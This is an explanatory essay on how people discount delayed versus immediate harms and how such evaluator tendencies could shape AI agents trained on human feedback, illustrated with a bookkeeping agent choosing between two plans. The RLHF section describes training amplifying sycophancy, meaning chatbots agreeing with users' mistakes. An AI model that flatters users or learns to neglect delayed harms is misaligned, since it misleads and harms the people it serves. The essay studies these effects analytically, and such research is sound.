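# How ordinary people weigh delayed and immediate harms when judging AI actions

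## What is being weighed, and how judgments become training signals

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with little supervision. It might book travel, write and run software, or keep a company's accounts. Some of the harm an agent can do is immediate, as when it deletes a file somebody needs that afternoon. Other harm takes months to appear, as when it miscodes an expense and nobody notices until the tax return. Developers train many AI systems partly on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a system's behaviour or their choices between examples of it. If the people who give that feedback (the evaluators) care less or more about delayed harm than immediate harm, an agent trained on their answers can learn to do the same.

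Economists and psychologists have long studied how ordinary people weigh immediate and delayed harm, but the question is new for AI. "Ordinary people" here means members of the public, survey participants and crowd workers without special training in AI or risk. Most of the experiments concern money, health or public programmes and did not involve AI. How far their results apply to AI agents is one of the open questions.

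### An agent with two plans

Suppose an agent that maintains a small firm's records finds that two databases disagree. Under plan A, it freezes invoicing for the afternoon to reconcile them, which is certain to cost the firm $400 in lost orders today. Under plan B, it leaves the mismatch alone, which costs nothing today but leaves a 20% chance of a $3,000 loss in six months. An evaluator picks the plan they think is better.

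Plan B's expected loss, the average over many such gambles, is 0.2 × $3,000 = $600, which is $200 more than plan A's. Someone who still picks B may have a good or bad reason, and the choice alone does not show which.

The delay is the time between the act and the harm, which is six months in plan B. It is easily confused with the time until the act. If the firm schedules plan A for next January, the act is far off but the delay is still zero, because the $400 is lost on the day of the act. If an evaluator judges an act differently because it is far off, that doesn't show how they weigh delayed harm, but a survey question about "the future" can change both the time until the act and the delay.

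The date on which someone collects a judgment is separate from the delay of the harm being judged. Evaluators usually answer before anyone knows the consequences (foresight feedback), though a developer could also ask them afterwards (hindsight feedback). *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had eight people rate chatbot answers straight after a conversation and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and it fell in 32 of those 40. With so few people, and trust the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change, this is at most weak evidence that it matters when people are asked. The study varied the date of the judgment but not the delay of any harm.

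### Discounting, and reasons for it

Temporal discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes, for any reason. Pure time preference means giving it less weight only because it is later, with probability, size and everything else equal. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economic research, made this distinction and argued that most attempts to measure time preference had also captured other reasons for discounting. For example, a person might give a later loss less weight because inflation may reduce the value of the $3,000, the firm may be richer by then and better able to absorb the loss, or a bookkeeper may catch the mismatch in time. A person can discount for any of these reasons without having a pure time preference.

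Probability discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it is less certain. It applies to plan B whether the possible loss would come in six months or tomorrow.

*Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes between discounting one's own future well-being and discounting other people's. This matters for evaluators because one who picks plan B is risking the firm's money, whereas the typical laboratory participant makes decisions about their own money, which is usually hypothetical.

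A simple model puts these pieces together. The weight a person gives to a possible harm is

weight = D(t) × p × h

where h is the size of the harm, p its probability, and D(t) the discount factor for a delay of t. D is 1 for immediate harm and, for someone who discounts, falls towards 0 as the delay grows. The model extends the standard economic one, which *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* gives as a discount factor times the utility of the outcome.

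Multiplying delay and probability has some experimental support. In *Comparison of multiplicative and additive hyperbolic and hyperboloid discounting models*, Białaszek, Marcowski and Cox (2020) ran two experiments in which 256 Polish students chose between a smaller sum that was immediate and certain and a larger one that was delayed and uncertain. Half the students faced gains and half faced losses, all hypothetical. Models that multiplied a delay factor by a probability factor fit the choices better than models that subtracted a separate penalty for each. For losses, the multiplicative models fit better for about 81% of participants in the first experiment and 73% in the second, by one standard measure. The probability factor in these models was a curve fitted to each person, so the plain p in the formula is a simplification.

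Two shapes for D dominate the literature:

- Exponential: D(t) = e^(−kt). The weight shrinks by the same percentage every month.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + at). The weight drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

The constants, k and a, measure how steeply a person discounts. The choice of curve matters little over short delays but a great deal over long ones. If both curves equal two thirds at six months, the exponential curve falls to about 0.017 at five years and the hyperbolic curve to 0.167. A $3,000 loss that is certain to occur in five years therefore counts as $52 under the exponential curve and $500 under the hyperbolic curve.

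People's choices about money tend to look hyperbolic, meaning that the annual discount rate falls as the delay grows. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, recounted by Frederick and colleagues, the typical respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But the pattern is weaker than these figures suggest, because when Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found that the rate no longer fell with delay.

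### What one choice reveals

Back to the firm. Plan A's harm is immediate and certain, so its weight is just $400. Plan B's weight is D × $600 for an evaluator who sees the true odds. That evaluator prefers B if D at six months is below 400/600, or about 0.67. This corresponds to an annual discount rate of roughly 125%, which is steep but well inside the range that studies of money have produced. (Most of those studies used gains, and people generally discount losses less.)

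Evaluators may not accept the stated odds. They choose plan B whenever D × p is below 400/3,000, or about 0.133. One evaluator accepts the 20% figure and has a D of 0.65. Another doesn't discount for time but puts the risk at 13%, expecting somebody to catch the mismatch. Both give plan B a weight of $390 and choose it. Their choices depend only on the product of D and p, so you can't tell from the record whether an evaluator discounted the delay or doubted the risk. Convincing the second evaluator that the risk is 20% would change that evaluator's choice, but it wouldn't affect the first, who already accepts that figure.

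Asking more questions helps, up to a point. An experimenter could vary plan A's cost until the evaluator no longer cares which plan the agent follows. This indifference point is $390 for both of these evaluators. The experimenter could then pose the same 20% risk with the loss due tomorrow. A rise in the indifference point to $600, for example, would isolate D only if the evaluator believes that a 20% risk stays at 20% for half a year. Frederick and colleagues doubted that people can believe this on instruction, since delay is "ordinarily—and perhaps unavoidably—associated with uncertainty."

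There is evidence that people are less sure of receiving a reward the longer it is delayed. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa, 2007) asked 31 students in Tokyo how sure they were of getting hypothetical money promised for later. They were about 60% sure of getting a reward a year away. Students whose confidence fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more steeply, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The paper concludes that doubt does not account for all discounting, but the support for this is thin because it relies on failing to find a second correlation in the same small sample.

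Białaszek and colleagues had participants trade delay directly against probability, and people treated a loss five years away much like a 76% chance of the same loss. Apparently not every delay converts into a probability this way, because people discount large delayed gains less steeply than small ones, but large uncertain gains more steeply than small ones. So people seem to treat delay (D) and probability (p) differently, even though a single choice cannot separate their effects.

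### From choices to a trained agent

Developers collect many such choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled a three-step method up to complex tasks. First, non-expert contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip. Next, a neural network called the reward model learned to give clips scores that predicted these picks. The chance of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2), where r1 and r2 are the two scores. Only the gap between scores matters, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so the model learns which behaviour people like better, not how good either is in absolute terms. Finally, the program learned by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers of language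 models follow the same steps with written answers, adding a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the 2017 version, a clip's score was the unweighted sum of the scores for its moments, which, according to a footnote, could be read as treating people as indifferent to when things happen. This does no harm within two seconds of video, but with plan B the loss comes six months after the clip ends, and it is disputed whether evaluators score the results they see or the ones they foresee.

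Evaluators' random mistakes do limited damage because they point in different directions. A slant that most evaluators share does more, because the reward model is fitted to predict their choices and learns the slant as if it were part of the goal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that collecting more data does not reliably remove such a slant, and training can then amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for chatbots that agree with users' mistakes. In its idealised model, training multiplies the original odds of a behaviour by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward scores and β measures how hard training pushes. In the firm example, if 70% of evaluators pick plan B, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. An agent that began by choosing evenly between the plans will choose B 70% of the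 time when β is 1, and 93% of the time when β is 3. Real training is messier, but the effect went in the same direction in experiments on flattery. Publicly available reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts tested. On those prompts, selecting the highest-scoring of many answers made the chatbot more agreeable, and on the rest it made the chatbot less so. The experiments did not test delayed harm, but the mathematics is not specific to flattery.

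### Side by side or one at a time

People's judgments can also depend on whether they compare options side by side or judge each one alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls the first joint evaluation and the second separate evaluation. In a well-known example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, relayed in Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), one dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and looks new. People who see only the intact dictionary value it more than people who see only the torn one do, but people who see both prefer the bigger one. *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains such reversals by proposing that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but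 anybody can see a torn cover.

Something similar happens with AI feedback. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate single chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and also choose between the same answers in pairs. The ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Part of that is noise, since human judges agreed with one another on only about 63% of the paired choices, and two equal ratings counted as a disagreement whenever the judge had picked a winner. But people also seemed to look for different things, favouring denser answers when rating singly and more accurate ones when comparing. Hsee's account would predict trouble with single ratings of the bookkeeping agent, because a $400 loss today is easy to judge alone, while a 20% chance of $3,000 in half a year is hard to judge without a comparison.

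### Three views of delayed harm

Researchers disagree about how delay affects people's judgments. One view is that delayed harm counts for less, so D falls well below 1. Earlier surveys about hypothetical life-saving programmes seemed to support this, showing the public heavily discounting the lives of future generations. A second view is that delay itself matters little, and D stays near 1 once uncertainty and other considerations are set aside. This fits Frederick (2003), which surveyed 401 respondents and found that many ways of asking about those programmes revealed no preference for people alive now. A third view is that people condemn an act more harshly when it is further away in time, an effect for which the formula has no term.

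## The view that delayed harm counts for less

If people give delayed harm less weight, they should accept a larger harm later to prevent a smaller one now. In the early 1990s, three economists asked Americans about that trade using human lives, prompted by a policy dispute over how to count future deaths. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a ban on asbestos, it counted a death avoided decades later the same as a death avoided at once. Analysts at the White House budget office wanted the agency to discount later lives just as it discounted costs, according to Resources for the Future's *Discounting human lives*, a 1992 account for general readers by two of the economists.

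### Later lives for lives today

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports three telephone surveys. In a typical question, the interviewer explained that pollution would kill 100 Americans this year and 200 in 25 years unless the government acted, and that the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. With these numbers, 68% of people chose to save the 100 now. The interviewer then asked again with a different number of later lives, higher for people who had chosen the present programme and lower for people who had chosen the later one.

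About 1,000 households in Maryland considered delays of 25 or 100 years. Another 564 around Washington, D.C. began with a delay of 50 years, and 1,000 across the country considered delays of 5 or 10 years. The table shows the median trade at each delay, which is the number of later lives at which half of respondents would choose each programme.

| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied D | Implied yearly rate | Survey |
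|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 0.43 | 16.8% | National |
| 10 years | 3 | 0.33 | 11.2% | National |
| 25 years | 6 | 0.17 | 7.4% | Maryland |
| 50 years | 11 | 0.09 | 4.8% | Washington |
| 100 years | 44 | 0.02 | 3.8% | Maryland |

The yearly rate is the constant discount rate that would produce each trade. For instance, a rate of 16.8% a year over five years gives e^(0.168 × 5), or about 2.3. The D column gives the discount factor, assuming respondents believed both programmes would work as described.

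Some respondents seemed hardly willing to give up lives saved now for more lives saved later. When the choice was between saving 100 lives now and 4,000 in 25 years, 38% chose the 100. When the alternative was 7,000 lives in 100 years, 47% did. But about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives, often because they felt responsible for future generations.

The yearly rate falls as the delay grows, which fits hyperbolic discounting better than exponential discounting. Differences between the surveys could explain part of the fall, but the rate was also lower for the 100-year delay than for the 25-year delay within the Maryland survey, where half the households heard each delay.

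People discounted lives about as steeply as money. The national survey also asked respondents to imagine winning a lottery and choosing between $10,000 now and a larger prize later. Over five years, the median discount rate was 20% for money and 16.8% for lives. People who always took the $10,000 now also discounted lives more steeply, as you would expect if some people give more weight to the present whatever the question. If so, they might well do the same when rating an AI agent.

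But some people chose the present programme because they thought the later victims wouldn't need it, not because they valued later lives less. In *Discounting Human Lives* (1991), their first report on the surveys, Cropper and colleagues found that 47% of those who chose the present programme both times gave as their reason that "lives in the future will be saved some other way." Dropping these people from the analysis lowered the average yearly discount rate from about 8% to 6.5% at 25 years, and from about 3% to 2.7% at 100 years. At 6.5%, it still takes about five lives in 25 years to equal one today, so this belief explains only a little of the discounting.

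Other reasons remained in the data. Among people who always chose the present programme in the national and Washington surveys, 11% and 15% respectively said that the future is uncertain. Another 21% and 32% said that one should live day by day, which is about as close as these answers come to a pure time preference. The surveys therefore measured temporal discounting for a mixture of reasons, and Frederick (2003) showed that the preference can disappear when the question is asked differently. The interviews also lasted only 12 to 15 minutes, and the order of the questions slightly affected the answers.

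The mixture of reasons makes a limited difference when training an agent. An evaluator who expects a bookkeeper to catch plan B's database mismatch reasons much like the 47%. An agent that learns from this evaluator's choice learns to leave the mismatch alone, whether or not anyone will catch it.

The preference for present lives also appears outside the United States. *Individuals' Rates of Time Preference for Life-Saving Programs in Developing Countries* reports surveys in six countries in Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia. Discount factors there were much lower than in a US sample, so respondents gave later lives even less weight.

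### Less distress about the same pain

One possible reason for these choices is that people feel less strongly about future suffering. Coleman and DeSteno tested this in four experiments with 4,698 Americans (*Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, 2024). In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half read that the accident happened that year, 2022, and the other half read that it happened in 2047. Everyone rated their own distress from 1 to 9, and then how much pain Mary felt.

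People who read about the 2047 accident felt less distress than the other group, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The two groups' estimates of Mary's pain did not differ reliably. A second experiment, in which 672 people read about Mary wheezing and short of breath, had a similar result, with a distress gap of 0.28 standard deviations.

Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people expect delayed harm to hurt as much as immediate harm but care about it less. That is slightly too strong, because finding no reliable difference in expected pain doesn't show that people expect equal pain, and the pain estimates differed by about 0.15 standard deviations in both experiments. If people do expect delayed harm to hurt a little less, that could explain some of why it distresses them less. However, a follow-up experiment that asked only about pain again found no reliable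 difference.

The second experiment also asked whether people would rather treat 3 patients now or 300 patients in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the 3) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2, so people leaned towards the 3. This is a stronger preference for the present than Cropper and colleagues found. At the median rate in their study, 300 lives saved in 50 years would be worth about 27 saved today, so people should have clearly preferred to treat the 300.

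A third experiment used real money. Each of 2,448 people could give any part of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, an anti-pollution charity, and keep the rest. The researchers carried out the decisions of five people chosen at random. One group read that donations would help people living today, and the other read that they would help people living 200 years from now. The average gift was $10.50 in the first group and $9.89 in the second. Lower empathy statistically accounted for the gap, but people reported their empathy in the same session as their donation, so the analysis cannot show whether lower empathy led to smaller gifts or the reverse.

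This gap is strikingly small. People gave 6% less to help others 200 years away, whereas the median respondent in the Maryland survey treated a life 100 years away as worth about 2% of a life today. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because gifts to charity don't directly measure how much people value lives. Still, the format of the question probably explains much of the contrast. Cropper's respondents had to choose between now and later, while each donor saw only one version of the charity. If the same holds for AI feedback, an evaluator who compares two plans could show much more discounting than one who rates a single plan.

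In the fourth experiment, 1,179 people read about Mary's breathing trouble either in the present or 200 years from now. Some of those who read about the future also spent 30 seconds picturing her facial expression and the sounds she was making, which raised their empathy to the level of people who read about her in the present. No one did this exercise for the present-day Mary, so it may raise empathy in general rather than close a gap caused by time. Either way, the result suggests that delayed harm is at a disadvantage in AI feedback, because an evaluator can see the frozen invoices in plan A but has to imagine the $3,000 loss in plan B.

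People's feelings about future harm can also differ from the principles they endorse. In the second experiment, people who had read about the future Mary felt less distress than the others but agreed more strongly that future people's well-being should count equally with that of people today (4.3 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale).

### The horizon people endorse and the concern they report

The psychologists Kyle Fiore Law, Stylianos Syropoulos and their colleagues have studied how far into the future moral concern extends. In the five studies of *Moral Future-Thinking* (2024), with 1,652 participants, people reported less concern for recipients further in the future, less obligation to them and less willingness to help them.

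In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) then tried to find the generation at which concern runs out, using five studies with 3,876 American participants. In two of the studies, people typed in how many future generations, each lasting 25 years, society or the government should consider when making decisions. About a fifth of participants had unusually even concern for all future people. Among the rest, the average answer was nine generations for society's decisions and eight for the government's, or roughly 200 years.

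These averages probably overstate the typical answer. The standard deviation was about twice the average, so a few very large answers must have pulled the average up. The question also opened with the statement that most people value protecting the world for future generations, which may have encouraged people to choose longer horizons.

Two further studies asked about obligation and concern across the next 100 generations, in blocks of five. In one, people divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and all later ones, and the present generation received more than half. Concern and obligation did not approach zero until about fifty generations out, or 1,250 years.

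People feel some concern for generations well beyond those they say decision-makers need to consider. These answers are compatible because concern fades gradually, and a person asked for a single cut-off can put it where concern is faint but not yet gone. Averaging also makes concern appear to last longer, since the average reaches zero only when nearly everyone's concern does. Listing 100 generations on the form also encourages people to report a little concern for the distant ones.

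Another of the 2025 studies supports this reading. In it, 528 people rated their concern for each of the next 50 generations separately, from 0 (none) to 3 (the highest level). Among the majority, average concern stayed at 1 or above for seven generations and fell to 0.92 at the eighth. The paper describes concern beyond the seventh generation as near zero, which understates the 0.92 average at the eighth. Still, concern became faint close to the eight or nine generations that people in the other studies had endorsed.

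In the model, a horizon shows where D reaches zero, but not how quickly D falls before then. Someone can say that nine generations matter and still value one life today as much as six lives in 25 years. An evaluator who sincerely believes in taking the long view may therefore discount steeply when comparing two plans. Respondents also give up nothing by stating a horizon, and Law and colleagues warn that their answers may partly reflect "idealistic aspirations."

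A short exercise can easily extend these horizons, at least during a survey. In the same study, a second group imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail where a child would later walk. They read that it makes no difference whether the child cuts herself in a week, a decade or a century, and then wrote about what they could do for future people. The researchers report that this group's concern extended about 1,000 years, compared with 250 years in the group that skipped the exercise. Some of the difference may come from participants politely agreeing with what they had just read.

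### How people judge those who help the future

If people discount future welfare, they might also think less of somebody who puts it first. Law and colleagues tested this in a 2024 preprint, *What We Owe the Present*. According to their summary of it, people rated an act that did the most good in the far future as morally worse than one that helped fewer people closer to the present. They also rated the person who chose the future as less moral, less trustworthy, and a worse leader and friend, and picked that person less often as a partner in economic games. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern and the Future*, see these judgments as an obstacle to policies that ask people to make sacrifices now for later generations.

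The result could matter for AI agents because a careful agent will sometimes look like that unpopular helper. Plan A, for example, costs the firm $400 today to avoid a larger expected loss in six months. If evaluators mark an agent down for causing visible losses now, the agent will learn to avoid them. The comparison isn't exact, because plan A costs and benefits the same firm, while the helpers in the preprint passed over one group of people to help another.

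Evidence from Japan goes against this view. In *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost*, Inoue, Mifune and Saijo (2023) ran two studies in which 1,237 people judged the leader of a two-person group. The leader could take 2,400 yen for the group, or take 1,800 yen and leave more for later groups. Participants imagined being the other member, who stood to lose from the leader's generosity. The researchers had predicted that the generous leader would get a worse reputation. But in the first study, before participants knew how the leader would split the group's money, they rated the generous leader's character at 5.3 on average and the other leader's at 4.4. They rated the two decisions themselves about equally.

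The two results may be compatible. In the Japanese studies, the alternative to helping the future was keeping more money for one's own group, so the generous leader looked unselfish. In the American preprint, the alternative was helping somebody else, and the person who chose the future had turned down people in the present who could have used the help. Perhaps observers dislike seeing a closer person passed over, and a delay matters mainly because it makes the recipient a stranger. That would also explain why Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021), in *Biased benevolence*, found a similar penalty with no delay. People judged it less moral to help distant strangers when that meant not helping someone closer.

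People are not always less generous toward others in the future. In *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others*, as many participants chose to share with a person in the future as with a person in the present.

### The minority who do not discount

Law and colleagues estimate that 20–25% of Americans care about all future generations equally. They identify this group with a questionnaire from Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025), in which respondents rate their agreement with seven statements about concern for future people. Respondents rate each statement from 0 to 100 for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. A person belongs to the group if they score above 75 for the nearest date and no lower for any of the others.

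Members of this minority want society to consider 19 generations on average, ten more than the majority do. They give more to charities that focus on the future. They also rate people who help the future at the present's expense as more moral and more trustworthy than those who help the present, the reverse of the usual judgment.

The size of the group is uncertain. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) give a range of 3–20% in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, although all three also worked on the paper with the higher figure. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a different question in its surveys. According to a comment on *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, 18–34% of respondents preferred treating future people as equal, while 47–61% gave priority to people in the present.

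The questionnaire also cannot show that people who "do not discount" care equally about present and future people. Its nearest date is 1,000 years away, so someone could care much more about people today than about people in 1,000 years and still be put in this group, as long as their concern did not fall further after that. In the study with 50 separate generations, the minority's average concern for the last one was only 1.2 out of 3. Across the 15 studies in *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* (2026), future generations received less concern than unpopular groups in the present, even from people who normally care a great deal about the future.

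This minority therefore gives developers little reason to expect patient evaluators. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would mostly reflect the other three quarters or more, and nobody has shown that the minority weighs a harm six months away differently from the rest.

### From centuries to months

The shortest delay in the studies of lives, empathy and moral concern was five years, and many were much longer. An agent's harms usually arrive within days, months or a few years, and tend to fall on people who are already alive, often the same people who would have suffered the immediate harm. In most of these studies, a longer delay also changed who suffered. Someone who gives less to help people 200 years from now may be responding to the delay or to the fact that those people are strangers who do not yet exist. Uncertainty may add to the effect, which is why Law, Syropoulos and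 colleagues (2024) varied it together with generation in a separate task.

Cropper and colleagues found a hint that it matters who the victims are. Parents with children at home discounted lives more steeply than other people did when the delay was 25 years or more, but not when it was 5 or 10 years. The economists' explanation is that the children will still be young enough to need protection in five years but will be adults in 25. On that account, the delay mattered to parents because it changed whom the programme would protect.

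The five-year figure is the most relevant to AI agents, because most of the people at risk in five years are alive now. The discount is steep, with a life five years away counting for only 0.43 of a present one. But the same yearly rate gives a D of 0.92 for a six-month delay. Plan B's expected loss of $600 would then count as $552, still well above plan A's $400, so the typical respondent would choose plan A. Only people with much steeper rates would come close to choosing plan B. About 18% of respondents had five-year rates above 72%. A rate of exactly 72% gives a D of 0.70 at six months, and plan B has the smaller discounted loss only when D is below 0.67.

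This calculation assumes the same yearly rate over six months as over five years, which is doubtful because rates for money are much higher over short delays, and the rates for lives rose steadily as the delay shrank from 100 years to 5. Cropper and colleagues fitted two curves in which the rate changes with the delay. In one, the average rate starts at 34% a year and declines in a straight line as the delay grows, which gives a D of about 0.85 at six months and leaves plan A ahead. In the other, the rate is already 80% at one year and climbs without limit as the delay gets shorter. Answers about delays of five years or more cannot show which curve, if either, describes an evaluator who is thinking about next spring.

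## The view that delay itself matters little

On the second view, people who seem to discount delayed harm are mostly reacting to things that tend to come with a delay: more steps between act and harm, weaker links between the steps, and outcomes that are hard to foresee. Without these factors, D would stay close to 1. The wording of a question can affect which of them people think about. Plan B, for example, costs the firm $3,000 only if the mismatch goes unnoticed for six months, the wrong figure reaches the tax return, and the tax office imposes a penalty. Somebody could step in at any of these points.

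In Frederick's 2006 framework, people can discount a later outcome because it will do less good or harm when it arrives, or they can discount the good or harm itself. On the view that delay itself matters little, most people who seem to discount are doing the first. They expect less harm because the firm will be richer or the bookkeeper will catch the mismatch, which means a smaller h or p in the formula rather than a smaller D.

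### The same lives, a different question

In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) traced the widely varying answers in the 401-person survey to the wording of its life-saving questions. Each wording brings some considerations to mind, such as uncertainty about the future, and suppresses others.

In one version, respondents chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in "your generation", and the other would save 100 each in your generation, your children's and your grandchildren's. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) reports that 80% chose the equal split.

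That is hard to reconcile with the surveys by Cropper and colleagues, where most people preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 200 in 25 years. If the later generations are 25 and 50 years away, the median trades from those surveys make the equal split worth 100 + 17 + 9 = 126 present lives, against 300 for the other programme. Anyone who simply adds up lives and gives later ones even slightly less weight should reject the equal split.

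But people may not only be adding up lives. The question puts three generations side by side and includes the option of leaving two of them with nothing, which makes fairness hard to ignore. A person could discount future lives steeply and still choose the equal split because it leaves no generation out. So the 80% figure doesn't show that D is 1, though it does show that a steep discount found in one format can't be treated as a fixed measure of how much people value future lives.

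### Three generations in Britain

Graham and colleagues also worried that respondents might be drawn to equal shares, and designed a larger survey partly to test this. Interviewers from a national household survey questioned a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults face to face between 2013 and 2015. Each respondent chose among three government policies that cost the same. Some heard about policies to save lives, and others about policies to prevent disastrous floods that would damage homes, businesses and infrastructure.

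Policy C split the benefits equally in the first version of the question and gave more to each later generation in the second. The table shows the lives each policy would save, in millions, and the share of people who chose it. The flood policies followed the same pattern, but prevented 300, 200 or 100 floods instead of saving 3, 2 or 1 million lives.

| Version | Policy | Own generation | Children's | Grandchildren's | Chose it (lives) | Chose it (floods) |
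|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 2 | A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 2 | B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 51% | 40% |

The remaining 5–8% had no preference.

Every policy saves six million lives in total, so even a slight discount on later generations should make people prefer policy A. At a yearly rate of 3.5%, which Graham and colleagues use to represent standard economic practice, A is worth nearly twice as much as the second version of C. Yet fewer than a quarter of respondents chose A when lives were at stake.

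The second version also deals with the fairness problem. Its policies A and C are mirror images, so they are equally unequal, and a preference for equal shares gives no reason to choose one over the other. More than twice as many people chose C as chose A. Taken literally, the choice of C gives their grandchildren's generation more weight than their own.

This fits the first view poorly, but it doesn't quite fit the second either. If delay made no difference, people should have split about evenly between A and C or said that they had no preference. Something in the question seems to have made them favour the future. It may have been family feeling, since Graham and colleagues asked about "your children's generation", while Cropper and colleagues had asked about anonymous victims. It may also have been embarrassment, since Policy A benefits the respondent's own generation most and some people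 may not want to tell an interviewer that they would choose it.

These answers are also hard to use as a measure of delay, because the question varies who benefits much more clearly than when they benefit. All the policies would start next year and run for 30 years. For a respondent aged 70, the grandchildren's generation is already at school, so a policy could save some of those lives almost immediately.

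The flood results are probably the better guide to how people would judge an AI agent that handles a firm's records, because they concern damage to property and infrastructure. In those results, support for policy A rose to about three in ten. It was the most popular choice among people with no educational qualifications and among parents whose children had grown up. Exceptional winter floods hit Britain during the survey, which may have made some respondents keener on immediate protection and others more worried about future flooding. Either way, respondents showed less concern for later generations when they weren't asked about lives.

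The most relevant format for training AI systems is the one developers use, a comparison of plan A with plan B. This is much closer to the choice Cropper and colleagues offered than to a division of benefits among three generations. Both plans also affect the same firm, so there is no neglected generation to feel guilty about. The British answers show that people can be very generous to the future, but they were responding to a question that evaluators of AI agents seldom face.

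### Longer chains and weaker links

Wording can't fully explain the differences in people's judgments, because people also judge actions differently when nobody asks them to trade the present against the future. The psychologists Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann studied one reason for this, how closely an action is connected to its outcome, which they call causal proximity.

Plan B shows why proximity might matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the mismatch goes unnoticed, a 50% chance that an unnoticed mismatch reaches the tax return, and a 50% chance that the error then leads to a penalty. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, the 20% risk in the original example. Adding another uncertain step, or making any existing step less likely, would lower the risk further. The risk doesn't depend on how long the steps take, so it would still be 20% if the same three steps happened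 overnight.

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments with 1,302 participants. Engelmann and Waldmann varied the number of steps between an action and its outcome, and how strongly each step led to the next. Participants judged actions more leniently when the chain was longer or its links were weaker. The crucial factor connecting proximity to moral judgment was foreseeability, meaning how well the person who acted could have predicted the outcome.

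The effect of proximity was small, however, once the researchers controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with it. Knowing that a causal link existed at all changed judgments of permissibility and responsibility substantially. An evaluator who knows that the mismatch could reach the tax return may go a little easier on the AI agent because the penalty is several steps away, but one who doesn't know that the database feeds into the return will see nothing wrong with plan B.

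*The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (Engelmann, 2022) proposes that people can see a chain as a weaker connection than a direct cause, so they assume that the person who acted was less able to foresee the harm and judge that person more leniently. If this is right, strengthening the links should remove the leniency. A later paper, *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments* (Engelmann and Waldmann), found roughly that. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) summarises the result as proximity effects tending to disappear when people see the links as strong enough. This also fits the arithmetic. Three links that each hold 80% of the time carry the harm through about 51% of the time, but if each holds 99% of the time, they do so about 97% of the time, almost as often as a single link.

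*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* offers some evidence that closeness in the causal chain matters more than closeness in time. Participants judged two actors, one of whom acted after the other, and saw each as more of a cause and more deserving of punishment when that actor caused the outcome more directly. In one condition the victim was closest in time to the outcome, yet participants gave the victim almost no causal role or blame. Victims attract sympathy, so this is not a clean test, but acting last was not enough to make the victim look responsible.

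A longer causal chain may change more than an outcome's probability and foreseeability. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) studied robustness, the range of background circumstances in which an action would still produce its effect. Across three experiments, people held someone more responsible for an outcome when the connection between the action and the outcome was more robust. In the first experiment, a more robust connection also made the outcome more likely, but the other two controlled for this. Delayed harms will often be less robust. Plan B's loss might depend on the firm keeping the same software, bookkeeper and tax rules until spring, while plan A's $400 loss depends on almost nothing. An evaluator could therefore accept that plan B carries a 20% risk and still hold the agent less responsible for the loss.

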